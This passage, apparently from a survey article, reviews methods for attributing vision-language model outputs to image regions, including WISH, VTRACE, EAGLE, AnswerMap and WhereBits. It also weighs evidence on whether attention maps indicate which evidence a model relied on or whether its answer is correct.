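To test the selection, Wahba and colleagues blocked all the chosen heads from attending to the image at once and measured the change in the model's final output. On PASCAL VOC photographs, the log-probability of object words fell by 0.21 to 0.88 nats, depending on the model, which multiplies the probability by 0.81 to 0.41. On COCO, it fell by 0.53 to 1.75 nats. Blocking random sets of heads of the same size changed it by at most 0.04 nats.

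Heads chosen by DEX-AR's weights had about two thirds of the effect of those chosen by WISH. Heads chosen by the other criteria had at most 37%. One of those criteria used the object's true outline to pick the heads that attended to it most, so a head can attend strongly to the right object and still have little effect on the word.

The table compares the maps for LLaVA-1.5 on PASCAL VOC. Deletion measures the loss of log-probability as the highest-ranked pixels are removed from the image, and insertion measures it as those pixels are restored to a blurred version.

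| Map | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) | Overlap with object outline | Share of map inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 1.91 | 0.62 | 11.2% | 38.1% |
| DEX-AR | 2.48 | 0.48 | 40.5% | 31.5% |
| TAM | 2.66 | 0.43 | 49.8% | 57.2% |
| WISH | 2.71 | 0.37 | 50.9% | 51.0% |

TAM performs almost as well as WISH on deletion, even though the vectors it uses cannot affect the generated word. Those vectors evidently still encode where the relevant object is.

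Across six models, four datasets and both pixel tests, WISH beat TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 comparisons. DEX-AR did better at deletion on ImageNet for three models, and on both VQAv2 tests with GLM-4.6V. In that VQAv2 deletion test, the older Grad-CAM method did better than both (1.32, compared with 1.11 for WISH). WISH's maps had the highest overlap with object outlines for all six models on PASCAL VOC and for five of six on COCO. They did not have the largest share of their area inside the outline, so they cover more of the object but also spill over its edges.

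WISH measures the word's score at the head's own layer, a choice better supported by evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. When Wahba and colleagues instead ranked heads by their exact effect on the final output, the maps' overlap with the object outlines fell by 8 to 16 points. The new maps therefore looked less like the objects, but this doesn't establish that they were less faithful.

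The maps can still suggest why a model made a mistake. LLaVA-1.5 described a pie tin "with a knife in it" when the photograph showed scissors, and WISH's map for "knife" highlighted the scissors.

### Maps for words that name nothing

TAM's evaluation treats any bright region for "a" or "the" as an error, and DEX-AR's sentence maps give such words little weight. Wahba and colleagues found that this may discard real evidence. When one model's caption said that a woman "leads a horse", the map for the "a" before "horse" already highlighted the animal, an effect they call look-ahead grounding.

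They tested it on captions that introduced at least two objects. For each noun, they hid the region highlighted for the function word that introduced it and measured how much the noun's log-probability fell. They compared this with the drop from hiding the regions highlighted for the other function words. A map that was the same for every word would score zero. WISH scored 0.52 on average, and the next best methods scored 0.35. All seven methods scored above zero, so the effect doesn't depend on how WISH builds its maps.

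This shows that the map for "a" contains evidence specific to "horse". It is less clear whether the model used the horse to choose "a". Hiding the highlighted region made "a" less probable, but Wahba and colleagues did not compare this with hiding other objects. The maps also overlapped the upcoming object by only 2.7 percentage points more than they overlapped other objects. Some look-ahead is plausible, since choosing "a" requires knowing whether one horse or several will follow.

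### Following evidence through a chain of reasoning

Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, so evidence from a patch can reach the answer through dozens of intermediate words. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify two problems this creates for attribution.

Direct connections show only a small part of how an image patch affects the answer. In an example that depended on an officer's cap, a patch showing the cap ranked 164th of 176 by its direct link to the answer. Following the single strongest path, through words such as "wearing" and "badge", raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to second.

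The other problem is scale. Text tokens tend to outrank image tokens when a method ranks both in one list. For a question about how many dogs were in a photograph, the top ten tokens from two earlier methods included option letters and punctuation but no image patches.

The VTRACE method first scores how much each token directly contributes to every later token. For each layer, it takes the vector that attention moves from the earlier token and subtracts the average vector for that token's type, image or text, to isolate what distinguishes the token. It then measures how far the result points in the direction of the later token's total attention update. It keeps positive results and averages them over the layers.

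The scores form a matrix W, which VTRACE scales so that its largest entry is 1. Multiplying W by itself gives the contributions along all two-step paths, a third factor gives the three-step paths, and so on. With a factor γ that sets how much longer paths count, the total is

R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

The sum is exact because tokens contribute only to later tokens, so every path is finite. If a patch contributes 0.1 directly to the answer and 0.5 to "badge", and "badge" contributes 0.6 to the answer, the patch's total contribution with γ = 1 is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. VTRACE then multiplies each token's total contribution to the answer by 1 plus the total contribution it received from earlier tokens, which also credits the token for evidence that only passes through it.

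To put image and text scores on one scale, VTRACE measures how much the response's log-probability falls when it masks all the image tokens, all the prompt's text tokens, and then both. If the drops are 2, 5 and 9, the Shapley values are (2 + 9 − 5)/2 = 3 for the image and (5 + 9 − 2)/2 = 6 for the text. VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that their total is half that of the text scores, which doesn't change the order of the patches.

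Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using fixed responses from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. VTRACE scored best on all six, whether ranking image tokens alone or image and text tokens together. In the joint test, it improved the average insertion score by 7.1% and the average deletion score by 18.0% over the strongest competitor.

| Version | Joint insertion (higher is better) | Joint deletion (lower is better) |
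|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the average vector | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling image and text | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Most of the benefit comes from the indirect paths. Rescaling helps only a little, even though its calibration and the test both measure how much the response's probability falls when tokens are missing.

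Adding up paths has the same weakness as attention rollout, because it assumes that what "badge" passes on includes a share of everything it received. If the answer depended only on the grammar of the word "badge", the calculation would still credit the cap. The deletion results suggest that the assumption often works as an approximation, but they test the ranking of the input tokens, not individual paths.

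### Searching from outside the model

EAGLE avoids such assumptions by using only the model's output probabilities. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, divide the image into about 64 regions that follow its edges. For a set of regions S and a chosen word, they calculate

F(S) = p(word | only S visible) + 1 − p(word | S hidden)

The first term is high if S is sufficient for the word, and the rest is high if S is necessary. The search starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises F the most. The order in which regions are added and the size of each gain determine the map.

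Combining the two terms helps with redundant evidence. Suppose either wheel of a bicycle is enough to give "bicycle" a probability of 0.9, and the probability is 0 with neither. One wheel scores 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, a patch of road scores 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, and both wheels together score 0.9 + 1 = 1.9. The search therefore selects one wheel and then the other.

EAGLE also estimates whether a word came from the image or from the text. It tracks the word's probability as regions appear in the selected order and adds up how far that probability rises above its lowest value. A word such as "of" may have a probability of 0.95 throughout and score zero.

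For object words in LLaVA-1.5's captions, EAGLE scored 0.640 on insertion and 0.205 on deletion, compared with 0.386 and 0.416 for TAM. These tests favour EAGLE because its search maximises almost exactly what they measure. Wahba and colleagues found that EAGLE beat WISH on insertion for all six models but lost on deletion for five. Their deletion test filled the removed areas with an average colour, while EAGLE's search had used black.

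The search is also slow. Ordering 64 regions takes 64 × 65/2 = 2,080 evaluations of F, each of which needs two runs of the model. Chen and colleagues report 283 seconds for one word in LLaVA-1.5 and 436 seconds in a Qwen2.5-VL model of similar size. On newer hardware, Wahba and colleagues measured 175 to 226 seconds per word for EAGLE and less than a tenth of a second for WISH. But EAGLE needs little memory beyond the model and can explain any model whose word probabilities are available.

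## Do attention maps show what a vision-language model's answer rests on?

An attention map takes less compute than any other explanation of a VLM's answer, because one run of the model produces all the weights. As with text models, people who argue over these maps mix up three claims: that the model needs its attention to the image, that the answer depended on the bright regions, and that a sharply focused map is a sign of a correct answer. Evidence for one claim is little evidence for the others. For example, a model may need the image and attend to the right part of it but still answer wrongly.

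### Does the model need its attention to the image?

Text tokens can receive information from visual tokens only through attention, so any answer that uses the image must depend on attention to visual tokens. Experiments can still measure how much an answer depends on the patches that receive the most attention.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters, in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*. Masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary. But masking a patch removes its content and leaves the attention mechanism intact, so the experiment shows only that accuracy depended on those patches.

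The main results also don't include a figure for masking a random 30%. For a rough comparison, Lan and colleagues removed 75% of LLaVA's visual tokens at random, and its performance on POPE, a test of object presence, fell by only about 3%. The most attended patches therefore seem to matter more than average ones, although the two procedures differ.

### Does focused attention signal a correct answer?

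Mann and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a sharp attention map means that an answer is reliable. They averaged the attention that the answer's tokens give to the image and scaled it so that the weights mₛ of all patches add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy of the map at each layer:

H = −Σₛ mₛ log mₛ

The entropy is 0 if one patch receives all the attention, and log 576 = 6.36 if LLaVA spreads its attention evenly over 576 tokens. The second measure is the number of separate regions that remain when only the brightest part of the map is kept.

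Neither measure was related to correctness. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of regions. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports results from the same project, so it is not an independent replication.

About two thirds of these questions were about counting or spatial relations. Counting five dogs may require attention to five places, while checking for one dog may not, so opposite relationships could cancel out in the combined data. But the measures also failed on POPE alone. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is chance).

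| Predictor of a correct answer on POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on one layer's residual stream | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The comparison favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples of right and wrong answers. When Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 features of the attention maps, it was right 52% to 55% of the time. A larger classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached an AUROC of 0.725. Attention therefore carries some information about correctness, but a person could not see it in a heatmap. The probe's advantage also depends on the benchmark. For PaliGemma on the general questions in VQAv2, the probe scored 0.795, while the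 probability of the answer scored 0.892.

Entropy and the number of regions describe the shape of an attention map but not where in the image the attention falls. A tight focus on the wrong object has the same entropy as an equally tight focus on the right one. These results are therefore evidence against treating sharpness as a sign of reliability, but they don't show whether attention to the right place is a better sign.

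Other findings suggest that where attention falls is not a reliable sign either. In *Same Attention, Different Truths*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that objects a model invents receive as much visual attention in the middle and late layers as objects that are in the image. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases where the attention map highlights the correct region but the text gives the wrong attribute.

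The error can arise after the model has processed the image. Mann and colleagues asked PaliGemma whether a dog was wearing a collar. Its attention formed one compact region, and it wrongly answered "no". The logit lens showed the correct answer gaining strength through the first ten layers, then falling behind the wrong one by layer 14.

### Deep layers often find the evidence

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, examined this kind of error on a larger scale. They used questions for which people had marked the part of the image containing the evidence, such as a line of text on a receipt. For each layer, they measured how well attention ranked the tokens in the marked region above the others.

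In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, the AUROC was 0.594 for the first half of the layers and 0.795 for the second half. In the largest Gemma 3 model, it was 0.554 and 0.681. Liu and colleagues then used about 100 labelled examples to select the best tenth of each model's layers and smoothed away isolated bright patches. This raised the AUROC to 0.852 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.812 for Gemma 3. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in four VLMs that read text presented as an image. The evidence received no more attention than other tokens in roughly the first half of the layers, but much more from the middle layers on.

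Attention in deep layers also favoured the marked evidence when the model answered wrongly, which Liu and colleagues call "seeing but not believing". "Seeing" overstates this result, since attention weights don't show what information a head moves. Veikherman and colleagues provide better evidence that models fail to use information they have, because their probes recovered the correct attribute itself from the visual tokens.

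Liu and colleagues also used the maps to change the input. They multiplied the brightness of each pixel by

α + (1 − α)e

where e is the pixel's smoothed attention score and α is 0.5. A region with a score of 1 keeps its full brightness, while a region with a score of 0 becomes half as bright. Asked the same question about the altered image, the four Qwen and Gemma models gave 4.6 to 6.5 percentage points more exactly correct answers.

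The largest gain, 11.1 points, was for LLaVA-NeXT with 7 billion parameters. But Liu and colleagues had trouble extracting attention from the LLaVA and InternVL models, so they used Qwen2.5-VL to make the masks for those models. LLaVA's improvement is therefore not evidence about its own attention. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the gains show that attention located useful evidence, but not that the original answers relied on that evidence. When an answer changes from wrong to right, it suggests that the original run made poor use of it.

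### Building a map from the model's answers

*AnswerMap* (2026) tests attention against a map made without any access to the model's internals. The method cuts the image into K horizontal and K vertical strips, shows the model one strip at a time and asks whether the item in question is present. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" give a probability for each strip. The value of the cell where row i crosses column j is the product of the two probabilities:

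Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ(row) × pⱼ(column)

Suppose a dog is in the top left of an image with three rows and three columns. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 for the rows and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the columns, the top left cell scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and no other cell scores more than 0.09. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 queries, one for each row and column. Occlusion, which hides one cell at a time and measures the change in the answer, takes 65. Because the method needs only the probabilities of two words, it also ran on GPT-6 Sol through OpenAI's interface.

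With two objects, the map can highlight places that contain neither. If a second dog is in the bottom right, the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all get a high probability, so the map highlights all four corners, although only two contain a dog.

The paper applies two tests to each map. In the agreement test, the model writes the coordinates of a point to locate the described object. The AUC is the probability that the map ranks the cell containing this point above a random cell. The deletion test greys out the eight highest-scoring cells of an 8 by 8 grid and counts how many correct answers change. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. RefCOCOg contains phrases that each describe one object in a photograph, TextVQA contains questions about text in photographs, and GQA contains questions about objects and their relations.

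| Map | Agreement with the model's pointing (RefCOCOg) | Answers changed by deletion (TextVQA) | Answers changed by deletion (GQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.656 | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| TAM | 0.693 | 33.2% | 8.8% |
| Attention, selected layer | 0.380 | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3% | 4.2% |
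| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2% | 4.5% |

Attention did worse than chance on agreement, but on TextVQA, deleting the regions it highlighted changed more than twice as many answers as deleting random regions. On GQA, deleting them did no better than random deletion, so the result depends on the questions even within one model.

It also depends on the model and the layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the selected attention layer had an AUC of 0.634, clearly above chance. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the layer that the paper calls the best had a lower AUC than the last layer. But that layer's map did follow the object slightly, with a correlation of 0.22 between the map's centre of mass and the model's point, compared with −0.04 for the last layer.

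*AnswerMap* attributes the low AUC to attention sinks, but a few sinks cannot explain it, because the AUC depends only on how the tokens rank, not on how much attention each receives. If five sinks among 200 tokens always outranked the object and the other tokens ranked at random, the AUC would be about 0.49, close to the chance level of 0.5.

A wider pattern of attention to the image's border is a more likely explanation. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) found that four recent VLMs give a disproportionate share of their visual attention to patches along the border. In a 16 by 12 grid, 52 of the 192 tokens lie on the border. If all of them outranked an object in the interior and the rest ranked at random, the AUC would be 0.5 × 140/192 = 0.36. Nobody has tested whether border attention explains the result here.

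The agreement test also favours AnswerMap, because pointing to an object and saying whether a strip contains it are similar tasks. Attention during an answer may also serve other purposes. In addition, a strip can leave out context that the original answer needed. For example, a question about the cup to the left of a plate is hard to judge from a strip that shows only the cup.

Deletion is the more demanding test, and in the larger models AnswerMap's lead over occlusion shrinks to less than one percentage point. Deleting the regions AnswerMap highlights changed 51.1% of answers in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 45.8% in the 30-billion-parameter one, compared with 50.3% and 45.0% for occlusion. In an InternVL model, the figures were 50.4% for AnswerMap and 50.0% for occlusion. AnswerMap's main practical advantage is therefore speed. In the smallest model, it takes 0.4 seconds per map,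 compared with 1.8 for occlusion.

Some answers may have changed more because the deletion damaged the image than because it removed evidence. The 4-billion-parameter model answered some TextVQA questions correctly even with the whole image deleted, yet 22% of those answers changed when only AnswerMap's region was deleted.

The highest value in an AnswerMap helps identify wrong answers, unlike the shape of an attention map. When the model answered "yes" to a POPE question, this value separated objects that were present from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.833. A "yes" to a question about a dog is probably wrong if the model recognises no dog in any single strip.

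### Separating the question from the sinks

Sinks do much more harm when a method uses only the map's highest point. *Bits, Not Boxes* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averaged the attention of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL over all heads and layers while the model answered questions about everyday photographs from COCO. The map's highest point was the top left token for 89% of the questions. It fell on the object asked about only 9.7% of the time, whereas a random token would do so 19.3% of the time.

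Fu and colleagues compare attention under the question with attention under a generic request to describe the image. For visual token n in one head, the score is

d(n) = log₂ P_question(n) − log₂ P_generic(n)

where P is the token's share of the head's attention to the image. Suppose a sink has a share of 0.80 under the generic request and 0.76 under a question about a dog's collar, while the collar's share rises from 0.01 to 0.04. The raw map still peaks at the sink. But the collar's score is log₂ 4 = 2, and the sink's is log₂ 0.95 = −0.07, so the new map peaks at the collar.

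This comparison locates the object only in some layers. To find them without labelled boxes, Fu and colleagues separate two effects of a question on a head. It can change the total share of attention that the head gives to the image, or it can move attention from one part of the image to another. They measure the second effect in bits:

bits = m Σₙ P_question(n) log₂ (P_question(n) / P_generic(n))

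Here m is the head's total attention to the image when the model is given the question. If a head gives half its attention to an image with two patches, and the question changes their shares of that attention from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, the result is 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 bits. The WhereBits method subtracts the bits that the same two prompts produce with a plain grey image, then gives more weight to layers with high values.

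Averaged over six VLMs, WhereBits hit the object in 72% of COCO questions, compared with 22% for average attention and 20% for random tokens. Choosing layers by changes in total attention to the image instead lowered WhereBits' hit rate by 11 points. So a layer that attends more to the image when given a question doesn't necessarily locate the object.

Average attention ranked the object's tokens above the others with an AUROC of 0.670, although its highest point was hardly better than random. Much of its information about location lies below the peaks, so a test that uses only the peak will miss it.

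No single layer is best for every task. In a small InternVL3 model, the later of two useful groups of layers found the object in 71% to 72% of cases on RefCOCO, where a phrase describes the object. On COCO questions, the same layers found it in only 45% to 49% of cases, while an earlier layer reached 58%.

### Selecting attention heads

Averaging attention maps over heads can hide the few heads that find the object. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that a handful of "localization heads" consistently attend to the region that a phrase describes. These heads' maps can locate objects without further training. *AnswerMap* reports that such heads performed no better than noise, but it selected them separately for each example. The original method selects them using a set of calibration images, so this result does not refute it.

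An attention head that locates an object doesn't necessarily affect the answer. In knockout tests by Wahba and colleagues, heads chosen by their estimated effect on a word influenced it more than heads chosen by five other criteria. In the examples in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), the average attention map falls on the described object, even when it includes only 20 selected heads. Masking those heads makes the model draw its bounding box in the wrong place.

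Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, compared heads chosen by their attention with heads chosen by their effect. They showed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. They replaced the queries of selected heads at the last token with those from a run in which the answer was in a different panel. If those heads determine which panel the model takes the letter from, the model should now give the letter from that other panel.

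It did so in 74.0% of cases when they replaced the queries of 32 heads chosen by the effect of such swaps. It did so in 64.2% of cases when they used 100 heads that *Gaze Heads* (2026) had selected because their attention follows the region being described. Twenty-three of the 32 heads were also among the 100. Selecting heads by attention therefore helps identify those that matter, but it also includes many that matter less for this task.

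Yet blocking the 32 heads from attending to the image left 88.2% of answers unchanged. Tokens between the name of the shape and the end of the prompt had also received information about the letter from the image and could pass it on. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked this second route too, only 2.6% of answers stayed the same. When only the token naming the shape and these 32 heads could attend to the image, 95.1% of answers stayed the same, compared with 4.8% when random heads replaced the 32.

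In this task, the heads' attention maps show where the model gets the answer, even though blocking only these heads has little effect. But a map made only at the last token leaves out information already gathered at earlier tokens.

### Tasks and training

The map that best locates the object doesn't always best predict the effect of removing patches. Fu and colleagues removed and restored parts of the image in the order given by each map and tracked the probability of the original answer. WhereBits did best on COCO, but average attention and three other maps beat it on TextVQA. They note that these four maps retain the amount of attention on each token, which the WhereBits ratio discards, but they don't know whether this explains the reversal.

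In *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) combine attention over all heads and layers, much like the average map that failed on COCO. But they report that a deletion test supports their maps for charts and other data visualisations. The difference between tasks may help explain this. As in TextVQA, the answer to a question about a chart often depends on a few labels or marks, and removing them leaves little else to answer from, whereas a question about a kitchen may still be answerable from the rest of the room.

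Training can shape an attention map directly. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) added a separate attention module to a VLM. The module extracts visual information for each reasoning step and inserts it into the text. They report that this makes each step easier to interpret.

However, when the final answer was correct, training also rewarded the module for matching another model's attention map. A map that looks right may partly reflect this reward, and the module's maps don't show what an ordinary VLM attends to.

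Training can also strengthen the link between a VLM's own attention and its answers. *NAS-PO* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that influences where a model attends. The paper tests the method by removing the most attended patches in one run and the least attended patches in another, then subtracting the rate of changed answers in the second run from the rate in the first. With 15% of patches removed, the difference was 0.31 for the new method and 0.13 for a model trained with GRPO, a standard method. Comparing the two runs controls for the general effect of removing part of an image, which Mann and colleagues' masking experiment did not do.

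The faithfulness of attention can vary from image to image, even for one model and one way of reading its attention. *AnswerMap* (Song et al., 2026) reports this variation and also finds that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. This would happen when the evidence is redundant, such as when a photograph shows two dogs and the question is whether there is a dog.
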